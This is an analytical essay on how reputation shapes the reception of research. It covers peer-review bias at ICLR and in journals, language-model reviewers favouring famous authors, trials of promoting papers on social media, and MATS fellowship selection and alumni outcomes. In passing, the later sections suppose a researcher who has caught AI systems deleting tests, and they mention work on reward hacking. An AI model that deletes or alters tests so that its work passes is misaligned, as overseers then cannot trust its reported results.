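ICLR hides authors' names but lets them post preprints, so a reviewer can often find out who wrote a paper by searching for its title. Zhao and colleagues treated a paper as open in practice if it was on arXiv before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, and as blind if it was still not there when ICLR announced its decisions in late January 2026. They excluded papers posted in between. Among the 13,726 submissions with a final decision, this gave 5,189 open papers and 6,700 blind ones.

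Zhao and colleagues measured reputation mainly by the author's institution, which they placed in one of ten tiers. They based universities' tiers on a world ranking and used a language model to judge the research prestige of companies. For each group of papers, they calculated how much the average rating rose with each step up the tiers. Since most papers have several authors, they did this using the first author's tier, the highest tier among the authors and the average tier of all authors.

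| Whose reputation | Rise per tier, blind papers | Rise per tier, open papers | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 |
| Highest-tier author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the slopes differ significantly for the highest-tier author and the average author, but not for the first author. The result for the highest-tier author would no longer be significant after correcting for the three tests.

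Ratings rose with reputation even for the blind papers. Authors at better-known institutions may write better papers on average, with more computing power and more colleagues to read drafts, and some reviewers may guess who they are. When reputation was averaged over all authors, the slope among blind papers was about 70 per cent of the slope among open ones. Only the remaining 30 per cent or so can reflect how reviewers respond to seeing an author's name.

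That remainder is small, adding up to between 0.06 and 0.19 rating points over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top. ICLR reviewers choose from the scores 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If one of four reviewers gives the next higher score, the average rises by 0.5, well over twice the largest estimate.

Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of making names visible with a short formula:

Δ(π) = γ · (π − π̄)

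Here π is an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, π̄ is the average reputation of everyone who submitted, and γ measures how strongly reviewers respond to reputation. Δ is the number of rating points the author gains or loses when reviewers can see who she is. With γ at 0.19, the largest estimate for the whole range, and an assumed π̄ of 0.4, an author with a reputation of 0.1 at a little-known institution would lose about 0.06 points (0.19 × (0.1 − 0.4)). An author with a reputation of 0.9 at a famous laboratory would gain about 0.10 points (0.19 × (0.9 − 0.4)).

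Zhao and colleagues assume that reviewers who can't see an author's name treat that author as average. The formula therefore implies that reputation helps famous authors at the expense of unknown ones, and that unknown authors gain whenever reviewers can't see names. Sun and colleagues found no significant gain for unknown authors when ICLR hid names.

A few hundredths of a point can change the outcome only for a paper near the line between acceptance and rejection. For open papers, each step up in the highest author's tier was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of reaching an average rating of 4.5, which is close to that line. The increase was 0.2 percentage points for reaching a rating of 2 and 0.3 for reaching a rating of 7. Many papers have ratings near the middle of the scale, so the same small increase in every paper's rating would move more of them past a threshold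 there. The larger effect at 4.5 therefore doesn't show that reviewers pay more attention to names when they are undecided.

### Problems with using preprints as a test

The ICLR 2026 comparison depends on authors' decisions about when to post. Well-known laboratories might post their strongest papers early and hold back the doubtful ones, while unknown authors post everything or nothing. Ratings would then rise more steeply with reputation among the posted papers, even if no reviewer looked up a name. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who posted early did come from higher-ranked institutions, and they call their estimate an upper bound.

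The estimate may not be too high, because other problems push it down. Many reviewers of a posted paper never search for it, so those who do see the name must respond more strongly than the average suggests. The bug may also have revealed who wrote some supposedly blind papers during reviewing, which would make the two groups more alike.

Other studies of preprints at ICLR disagree with each other. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) looked at about 5,000 submissions from 2019 and 2020. Among the best-known authors, papers posted before or during review had a higher acceptance rate than other papers, but among the least-known they had a lower one. Both patterns were stronger when reviewers said they were less sure of their judgement, which makes sense if reviewers rely on names when they lack expertise. But Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose results Zhao and colleagues summarise, tried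 to isolate the causal effect of early posting over five years of the conference and found that it was small and about the same for authors of every reputation. If they are right, the steeper slope in 2026 is probably due in large part to which papers people chose to post.

Independent researchers may be largely missing from these figures. Zhao and colleagues gave no tier to hospitals, government agencies, national laboratories or affiliations that the language model couldn't identify. An author who writes "independent researcher" in her profile would most likely get no tier either. If she wrote the paper alone, the paper would drop out of the analysis by institution, and if she had a co-author at a university, only the co-author would count. If she had invented a name for her one-person organisation, the model might have treated it as an unknown company and put it in tier 8 or 9. Citation-based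 measures can also miss independent researchers, since Bharadhwaj and colleagues left out authors who had no Google Scholar page.

### AI reviewers

Reviewers increasingly use language models to help write their reports, so a model's reaction to a name matters in itself. Models also allow cleaner experiments, because they can judge the same paper repeatedly without remembering it. Zhao and colleagues had five models rate 600 of the ICLR submissions. Each model saw the title, abstract and introduction, with either no information about the author or one of three descriptions, ranging from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

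In all of the five models except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rating rose by between 0.2 and 0.6 points from the lowest description to the highest. The average gap across all five stayed positive when Zhao and colleagues changed the instructions or supplied the whole paper. Its size is less certain, because they report averages of both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same default set-up.

Zhao and colleagues present this as support for their findings about human reviewers. That goes too far, because a model can favour famous authors whether or not ICLR's reviewers did. The descriptions were also more explicit than anything on a real title page. The models read that an author had published little, which a human reviewer would have to infer from an unfamiliar name.

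Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested a more realistic cue. They added invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby to ten papers from a leading general science journal. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then judged the papers as editor and as reviewer, giving 402,500 responses. In every field, it gave lower quality scores to papers attributed to the little-known universities. The effects on whether it recommended rejection were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

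Naming an author at all made the model more lenient as a reviewer. It recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often than when the paper was anonymous, a drop of about a quarter of the average rate. Every invented author had a university affiliation, though, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat someone without one.

The model also recognised who had really written six of the ten papers, although it had no internet access. Howell and colleagues attribute this to preprints and news coverage in its training data, and had to alter titles and abstracts before running the experiment. Newer models are trained on more text, so removing the names from a paper that has been online for a year may not prevent them from identifying its author.

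### When authors choose anonymity

Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous, which makes the effect of anonymity hard to measure. When a group of *Nature* journals offered anonymous review between 2015 and 2017, only 12 per cent of authors chose it. Of the papers that went to review, the journals accepted 25 per cent of the anonymous ones and 44 per cent of the others. Authors from the least prestigious institutions were about three times as likely to choose anonymity as authors from the most prestigious ones, so the gap could be entirely a selection effect rather than a penalty for anonymity.

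*The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) uses 156,015 submissions to IOP Publishing, which runs 57 physical science journals. The company began encouraging authors to remove their names but didn't check whether they had. Because it introduced the policy at different journals at different times between November 2020 and December 2021, the researchers could compare the change at journals that had adopted it with the change over the same months at journals that had not. This removes trends that affected all the journals.

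For first authors with no citations, the policy raised the rate of positive reviews by 2.4 per cent and acceptances by 5.6 per cent. For those with 1 to 100 citations, it lowered positive reviews by 1.8 per cent and acceptances by 4.6 per cent. Those with more than 100 citations also did slightly worse, but chance could explain the difference. These figures include the many authors who were encouraged to remove their names but kept them on, so the effect on an author who removes her name could be larger.

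This study gives unknown authors the strongest reason of any here to choose anonymity where a journal offers it. With names hidden, authors who had no citations yet gained acceptances as well as better reviews. Many of them were presumably doctoral students with a senior co-author listed after them, so hiding the names may have removed some help as well as some harm. An independent author working alone has no senior co-author whose name could help.

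### Why the estimates differ so much

A 42-point gap in rejection recommendations in finance and a fifth of a rating point at ICLR are hard to compare, but the finance effect is clearly larger. Part of the difference lies in what the reviewers saw. In the finance experiment, the title page named one of the most famous economists alive, while ICLR reviewers had to search for a name and usually found someone from a slightly better or worse university. Reviewers also disagreed about the finance paper when it had no name on it, which left plenty of room for a name to change their recommendations.

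Some studies find almost no bias, or bias in the opposite direction. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* is an example of the first. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 5,313 borderline submissions to ICLR to compare papers from high-ranking institutions with similar papers from elsewhere. Area chairs, who make the final decision after reading the reviews, were slightly less likely to accept the papers from high-ranking institutions. The evidence for this is weak, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00).

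The two kinds of finding may be compatible. Chen and colleagues matched papers partly on their reviewers' ratings. If reviewers had been generous to well-known institutions, a paper rated 6 from one of them would be a little weaker than a paper rated 6 from a lesser-known institution. An area chair who judged both on their merits would then accept the weaker paper less often. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found something similar at four economics journals, where reviewers and editors seemed to set a higher bar for authors who had already published a lot.

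At most conferences, an unknown author with a decent paper faces a small disadvantage, but chance affects the result more than reputation does. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of their submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, who reached different decisions on about a quarter of those papers. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that reviewers are fairly good at rejecting unacceptable work and much worse at ranking the rest.

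### Whether to post before review

The ICLR 2026 figures give a rough estimate of how much posting a paper first would hurt an independent author at a double-blind conference. An author at the very bottom of the reputation scale, again with an average of 0.4, would lose about 0.02 to 0.08 rating points if her name became as visible as it was for the posted papers. Near the acceptance line, a tenth of a point changed the chance of reaching a rating of 4.5 by about 3.5 percentage points, so posting would lower her chance by between one and three percentage points.

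The finance experiment suggests that the harm could be greater. A conference reviewer who finds the preprint learns that its author is unknown only after taking on the paper. This resembles the version of the experiment in which Inoua did worst, with a rejection rate 17 percentage points higher than the anonymous paper's. If one reviewer in four finds the preprint and reacts that strongly, the chance that any given reviewer recommends rejection rises by about four percentage points.

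Both estimates are crude, but a few percentage points is small compared with the benefits of posting. The author gets a public date on her result, and specialists can read it and reply during the three and a half months that ICLR takes to decide. People in the field have often moved on by the time a conference accepts a paper, so those months may matter more to her than the conference does. To post on arXiv, she first has to meet its rules on endorsement and position papers. LessWrong has neither rule, but a reviewer can learn her name from a post there just as easily.

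Keeping the paper offline may also protect her less than it used to. Of the ICLR 2026 submissions that had a decision and were on arXiv by May 2026, 61 per cent were posted there before reviewing started, and their authors came from better-known institutions on average. A reviewer who searches for a title and finds nothing could suspect that the author is unknown. Smirnova and colleagues describe the same risk for voluntary anonymity. If most people with a reputation show it, hiding one's name starts to look like an admission of having none.

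Waiting to post makes more sense when she needs the acceptance itself, for instance to satisfy a funder or an employer, and when she expects the paper to be borderline. It also makes more sense if few reviewers will know the topic well, since the less confident reviewers at ICLR seemed to rely on names most. It makes less sense if she has a well-known co-author, because the name a reviewer finds is then more likely to help. If she waits, she can still post once the decisions are out. In Sun and colleagues' data, authors posted about 55 per cent of ICLR's 2018 papers after the decision date, compared with 12 per cent in 2017, when reviewers could still see names.

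## Trials of promoting papers on social media

A share from an X account with a large following may get specialists to open a preprint. A comparison of machine learning papers suggests that such a share roughly doubles a paper's citations. Trials in biology and medicine, in which researchers chose at random which papers to share, have mostly found a small gain or none. The trials are better evidence about cause and effect, but the comparison comes from the field that AI safety researchers publish in.

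### Two accounts that share machine learning papers

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for people on X who regularly post new preprints to a large audience and don't mainly promote their own work. They found only two, Aran Komatsuzaki and a user called AK. By October 2023, AK had shared 9,171 different papers, about five a day. Half of the papers in the study were shared on X within 24 hours of appearing on arXiv.

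Weissburg and colleagues then paired the shared papers with unshared ones, matching them on nine variables:

- year of publication
- journal, conference or other venue
- whether the paper is free to read
- number of authors
- the first author's h-index (the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each)
- the highest h-index among the authors
- the first author's total citations
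- the highest citation total among the authors
- topic, which a language model estimated from the title and abstract

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. Papers that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches. The abstract describes the shared papers' medians as two to three times higher, though the ratio for AK is about 1.7.

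The nine variables omit much that could attract both AK and later citations. They don't record whether a paper's code is public, though *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, reports that papers with public code at five leading AI conferences average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. They also don't record who funded the work, which *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links to citations. Weissburg and colleagues couldn't match on institution because the affiliation data were too incomplete. No variable captures whether a paper solved a problem that many researchers were working on at the time.

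They did try to check for hidden differences in quality. For 939 of their 7,222 pairs they found conference review scores, and the shared papers scored no better than their matches. They then used the scores to adjust their estimate:

effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

The adjustment subtracts the gap in high review scores from the gap in citations, to account for differences between papers that reviewers could also see. For example, if 60 per cent of shared papers and 40 per cent of unshared ones are highly cited, the raw gap is 20 percentage points. If 52 and 48 per cent have high review scores, the adjustment subtracts 4 points, leaving 16. In the real data, the raw gap was 19 points when "highly cited" meant above the median. The adjusted gaps were smaller but still clearly above zero.

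This adjustment works if hidden merits raise review scores and citations equally. Soundness might do that, but timeliness and hype probably raise citations more than review scores, which would leave the adjusted figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because AK often shares papers before reviewers see them. His posts may have raised some of the scores, and the adjustment would then remove part of the real effect.

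### Tweets about randomly chosen papers

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven life scientists with large Twitter followings tested whether tweeting about an article increases its citations. Each scientist took one journal in their field. Every month a coordinator drew five recent articles from the journal at random, and the scientist tweeted the first and did not mention the other four. Ten rounds per journal gave 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. The scientists wrote the tweets in their usual style and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

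The tweets clearly brought attention. At the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the tweeted articles had attention scores from the company Altmetric that were 81 per cent higher than the controls. These scores combine mentions in news, blogs and social media but consist largely of tweet counts, so the difference isn't surprising.

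Tweeted articles had 7 per cent more citations after three years in one database (8.6 against 8.0) and 12 per cent more in another (13.4 against 12.0), but chance could explain both differences. Branch and colleagues conclude that scientists probably can't raise their citations by tweeting. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second database, calculated from their p-value, runs from about 10 per cent fewer citations to about 35 per cent more. A doubling is therefore very unlikely for papers like these, but a gain that most authors would welcome is still possible. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles for a 12 per cent difference to reach significance. Even a trial of that size would miss a true effect of 12 per cent about half the time.

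A cardiology journal ran a similar trial, #TweetTheJournal, with less reach. Betz, Giordano and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, randomised 162 articles and posted half of them four times each from the journal's account. The account had 416 followers, though co-authors and the publisher could share the posts. After about a year, the promoted articles had higher attention scores, but not significantly more citations or more readers saving them in the reference manager Mendeley. The median article in each group had one citation, so there was little for promotion to change.

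Branch and colleagues also review four earlier trials, which appear here with the two newer ones.

| Journals | Promotion | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|
| A public health journal (130 articles) | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13% more after two years, not significant |
| European cardiology journals (694 articles) | Tweets with a day of free access | 12% more, not significant in a reanalysis |
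| Thoracic surgery | Tweets from 13 accounts | Gain of 3.1 against 0.7 in a year, disputed |
| *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal (48 articles) | Press releases, graphics, videos and posts on many sites | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Branch and colleagues (550 articles) | One tweet from a well-known scientist | 7% to 12% more after three years, not significant |
| Betz and colleagues (162 articles) | Four tweets from a small journal account | 26% fewer after a year, not significant |

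Four of the six estimates fall between 7 and 19 per cent. Each is weak evidence on its own, and the *Cephalalgia* campaign involved far more work than a tweet. But together they are more consistent with a real gain of perhaps 10 per cent than with no gain.

### How both results can be true

AK chooses what to share, and he may be good at spotting papers that people will cite anyway. Suppose that half of the papers on a topic will get 30 citations and half will get 10, whatever anyone tweets, and that the two kinds do not differ on any of the nine variables. If 80 per cent of AK's picks are of the first kind, but only 20 per cent of the matched papers are, his picks will average 26 citations and the matched papers 14. That is about the gap between the real medians, and his posts would have caused none of it. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*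 (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists tend to tweet papers with more citations than others from the same field and year, and that this tendency is strongest among scientists with the most followers.

The effect of a post may also depend on the field. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public, who don't write papers, as from science. AK's followers are presumably more likely to work on AI. They also benefit more from recommendations, because machine learning moves quickly and hundreds of new papers appear every day. The real effect of a post from AK could be several times larger than that of a post from a marine biologist.

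Even among scientists, few people who see a paper on social media go on to read or cite it. In the life-science experiment, the average tweet got 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the article. If one in 50 of the people who clicked later cited the paper because of the tweet, the paper would gain about a third of a citation, or 3 per cent of what the average control received. A trial of this size could not detect such a small effect. But 18 extra readers might matter a great deal to an independent researcher whose last paper had five.

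AK's posts probably do raise citations, but much of the gap probably reflects his taste. He could test this by picking two papers each day that he would be equally happy to share and tossing a coin to decide which one to post. After a year, he would have 365 randomly assigned pairs to compare.

### Whose papers get shared

Weissburg and colleagues' estimate applies only to papers that AK or Komatsuzaki shared, so it is of little use for judging an unknown author's chance of being shared. The author AK shared most often was the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine, with 85 papers, and Komatsuzaki's was Luke Zettlemoyer, with 31. These are small fractions of what the two men posted, so they weren't sharing only a few prominent researchers' work.

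The papers the two men shared leaned towards institutions in the United States and Europe. From 2018 to 2021, American papers made up a steady majority of those whose affiliation could be identified, while China's share of AI preprints was rising. Weissburg and colleagues don't accuse either man of bias. They note that researchers working abroad for American companies count as American, and that they found no affiliation for many papers. They didn't test whether famous institutions did better than obscure ones. Papers by independent researchers would most likely be among those with no identified affiliation, so the data can't show how often they get shared.

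Yang and colleagues have better figures on prestige, though they cover science as a whole. Among 20.9 million articles from 2012 to 2019, the top 50 universities produced 21.3 per cent of papers and received 30.5 per cent of the coverage on Twitter, or about 1.6 times as much coverage per paper as other institutions. In newspapers and other mainstream media the ratio was about 2.7, so social media is fairer to authors at lesser-known institutions. Better papers could explain part of the difference, but a university's rank still predicted coverage after Yang and colleagues controlled for citations and novelty.

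An unknown author could try to build her own following instead, but prestige affects that too. According to the American Economic Association, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna ran 80 Twitter accounts for invented PhD students between May and August 2022, and used them to follow 6,920 people interested in economics. In *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks* (2025), they report that people followed back 21 per cent more often when the profile named a top-ranked university. Every account had a university affiliation, so the trial did not test how people respond to researchers without one.

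### Who does the sharing

Citations accumulate slowly, and an independent researcher may care more about being hired or funded. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of promotion on hiring with 519 economists who were looking for jobs. Each had a tweet about their main paper posted on a shared account. For a random selection of them, an established economist in the same subfield then reposted the tweet with a short, usually neutral comment.

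The reposted tweets got 441 per cent more views. Participants whose tweets were reposted received about one more campus visit invitation than the control group's 5.4, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 2.04 for the difference. This result is fragile because a fifth of the participants didn't report their outcomes, and when Qiu and colleagues accounted for the missing reports, the range of possible effects included zero.

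Who reposted a paper mattered more than how many views it got. Candidates did better when the economist who reposted their paper had many citations, and also when that economist had fewer followers. In a commentary on the trial, *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, Rousseau (2026) takes this as a sign that not all publicity is good publicity. If the finding carries over to AI safety, a researcher with a paper on reward hacking should first try to interest a respected specialist on that subject, even one with a modest following.

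In the same trial, the clearest gains went to candidates from top-30 institutions, who received 2.1 extra campus visits. Recommendations seem to have worked best for people who already looked like safe choices, roughly as Merton would have predicted. Rousseau still expects that a scheme open to everyone would help candidates from outside the top departments most, since stars can accept only one job each.

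### Bluesky, recommendation feeds and GitHub

All of these trials took place on Twitter (now X), and many scientists have since left it or cut back. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) tracked 14,497 publications from January 2024 to March 2025. X carried more mentions than Bluesky throughout, but after the American election of November 2024 engagement with papers was split much more evenly between the two sites. The publications came from general science and library science journals, so the shift may have been smaller in machine learning. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalised feed of academic papers on Bluesky. Such feeds could help an unknown author if they select papers by topic, but would help her less if they select papers based on what well-connected people share.

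GitHub, where programmers share and collaborate on code, may be a better place than Twitter for an independent researcher's effort. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared papers' likes on Twitter with their citations a year later, using tweets from 2010 to 2019. Among papers with at least one like, the rank correlation was 0.035, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation for GitHub stars, which users give to projects they find useful or interesting, was 0.272 among papers with at least one star, and 0.374 for AI papers from 2024 and 2025.

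Guandalino and colleagues also trained a model to predict which AI papers would be among the 1,000 most cited after a year. One or two weeks after publication, GitHub reactions such as stars improved its predictions at least as much as information about the authors' past work did. That is encouraging for researchers without a track record, although well-known laboratories collect stars more easily. The stars also often belong to somebody else's project that only mentions the paper, such as a popular reading list, so they don't show that releasing code made people cite it.

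Our researcher could publish the exercises in which she caught systems deleting tests, for other people to run on their own models. A specialist could then check her claim without trusting her first. An author with a conceptual argument about deception has no code to release, and depends more on finding someone respected to share the argument.

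## What fellowship and mentoring data show about gaining credibility

Fellowships give independent researchers an organised way to find someone respected who will vouch for their work. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the more open programmes about its results. Its next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

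### What a fellowship adds to an unknown name

Suppose our researcher wins a place and uses it to work on her count of deleted tests. Her mentor may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute, three of the employers MATS lists, and will probably be a co-author of the paper, so a specialist who has never heard of her will see a name he knows. The mentor also reads drafts, catches mistakes before strangers find them, and introduces her to people who might use the result or hire her. Anyone who sees the fellowship on her CV knows that somebody has already picked her from a large number of applicants.

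Of these benefits, feedback most directly improves the paper. The others mostly change what people expect from it. The mentor's name also has a drawback, because readers tend to give the senior author the credit, as Merton's laureates described. A newcomer whose only paper has a famous co-author may still have to show that the ideas were hers.

Alumni seem to value both kinds of help. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey that asked how MATS had helped them. According to MATS, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the next three all concern how other people find or judge the researcher. Alumni chose whether to take part, so satisfied ones are probably over-represented.

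In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said they relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a reference from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than on credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

The interviewees explained this by a shortage of supervisors. An organisation with two senior researchers can train only a few juniors, and a hire who turns out to need constant help would take up too much of their time. MATS has an interest in the finding because it offers mentors' references. But it also reported a complaint that three-month programmes like its own are often too short to tell an independent thinker from someone who works well only under close supervision. The interviews were about hiring,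 so the finding may apply less to a specialist deciding whether to read a preprint, who has much less at stake than an employer.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

Applications for MATS's January 2027 cohort opened on 18 August and closed on 6 September. MATS says the general form took one to two hours in the previous round. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of it unless a particular test allows one (MATS, *Frequently asked questions*). Those who get through then apply to "streams", each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. They answer short questions or, for some streams, write a research proposal.

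The mentors are reading these applications now. MATS gives them until early November to hold interviews, set work tests and rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

More is known about the round for summer 2026, thanks to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records dated May 2026. Some of its written summaries contradict its tables, and the tables are the safer guide. In that round a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, the score was

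score = 0.50·r·R + 0.35·T + 0.15·S.

R stands for research skill, T for technical skill and S for soft skills. T was weighted 50 per cent machine learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. The multiplier r was 1 if the applicant's research experience matched the streams she wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

The multiplier lowers the scores of people who change fields. A research score of 3 adds 1.5 points to an applicant's total (0.50 × 1 × 3) if her experience matches the stream, but 0.9 if it lies in a distant field. The average first-time applicant scored 1.51, and the average first-timer whose application reached empirical mentors scored 2.44, so losing 0.6 points could easily decide whether a mentor sees her application. The grader may also have favoured well-known universities, as the model in Howell and colleagues'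 experiment did.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for the whole round.

| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Went on to a test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
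| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came before mentors were involved, when the scoring removed 1,187 people. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waiting list. Applicants who ticked the theory track did only slightly worse than those who ticked the empirical track, with 5.2 per cent receiving an offer compared with 6.4 per cent. However, applicants could tick several tracks, so some may have got in through another one.

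MATS now tells applicants to expect an acceptance rate of about 4 to 7 per cent. Kidd, who helps run the programme, put the rate at about 15 per cent in an older forum comment and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient.

Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows slower recent growth, from 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, in summer 2024, to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Both claims can be true if most of the growth came earlier, from a base of perhaps 70 applications. The recent near-doubling matters more to someone applying today, because the number of places has grown more slowly than the number of applications.

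Rejection is often not final. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers. Some had presumably improved or learned how to write the application. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so the gap may overstate how much reapplying improves a person's chances.

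### References from inside the field

Applicants could name two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those without one. This overstates the difference, because MATS collected references only after the first screen, and the second group includes 412 people with no recorded reference, most of whom probably dropped out early. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9 per cent, so applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were still about twice as likely to be ranked.

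Mentors may have been right to prefer these applicants. Someone who has already worked at a safety organisation has probably learned useful things there, whoever writes the reference. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at how 86 fellows in an earlier cohort performed. Mentors gave those with an inside referee an average of 7.65 out of 10 and the others 7.31. After accounting for central reviewers' scores of the applications, knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings.

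That result covers only people who got in, and those who got in without an inside referee probably had to be stronger in other ways. An inside reference could therefore be a good sign among all applicants even if it looks useless among fellows. The analysis also included so few fellows that it could have missed a modest effect.

Outsiders may find it more useful to know that 140 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation. Some of them surely knew people in the field, but an open application evidently lets in many researchers whom no insider has formally recommended.

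### What alumni do afterwards

The best-documented figures on MATS alumni come from a 2024 survey that MATS sent to people from its first four programmes. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment: 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent as independent researchers. A fellowship therefore does not always lead out of independent research. Some of the independent researchers may have preferred to work alone, while others may not have found a job.

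Because only 46 per cent of alumni responded to the MATS survey, the share working on alignment could fall within a wide range. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 told MATS that they worked on alignment. The true share was 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer.

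The newer figures are more favourable and harder to check. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It counted 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and over 7,400 citations. The employment figures in the 2025 alumni survey are hard to believe. Among the 18 respondents from the most recent group, 94 per cent supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company.

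Publication records are less affected than survey results by who responds. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers for each fellow. In the fifth to eighth cohorts combined, 203 of 295 fellows (69 per cent) had at least one publication after the programme. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 did, but those fellows had had only about six months to publish. The count doesn't measure whether specialists read the papers.

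Other programmes publish less. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses and has raised $35 million, advertises that a quarter of its graduates move into "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or say how many graduates the figure covers. AI Safety Camp, which runs on a few hundred thousand dollars a year at most, paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to progress a lot there might have done so anyway. SPAR, a part-time remote mentoring programme, and Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, serve many more beginners than MATS can, but no figures from either show how many participants would have entered the field without them.

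### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

A programme that admits one applicant in eighteen should have impressive alumni because of the selection effect, even if its fellows spend their three months on something unrelated to AI safety.

To compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, let s be an applicant's score, c the score needed for admission, and Y an outcome such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months later (1 for yes, 0 for no). The effect of the programme for people near the line is then

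τ = (average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c).

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that someone who scores 71 hardly differs from someone who scores 69, except in having got in. Researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. The comparison needs no randomisation and takes no places from strong applicants. Much of the outcome data is public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

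This makes sense because MATS's selection is noisy. In the 2026 analysis, information on application forms explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. If selectors can't predict performance well across all fellows, they probably can't predict which of two people ranked next to each other will do better.

In practice, MATS's clearest numerical cutoff is hard to use for testing whether the program helps, because it decided which applications reached the mentors, and people just above it rarely got a ranking, let alone an offer. A better test would compare the last people each stream accepted with the first it left on the waiting list. But some people on the list may have got in later or joined another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

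One cohort would also be too small. If 70 per cent of the 63 lowest-ranked fellows ended up working in AI safety, compared with 55 per cent of the 63 people on the waiting list, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 percentage points. A study of this size would miss a real gap of 15 points more than half the time. Pooling five such cohorts would reduce the standard error to about 3.8 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of that size.

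Nobody appears to have published this comparison for an AI safety fellowship. MATS, SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research have not, although MATS at least has the rankings and outcome records needed. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, plans to follow up the rejected applicants from its next cohort. In September 2026 MATS advertised for an analyst to measure what its programme adds, and conceded in *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be".

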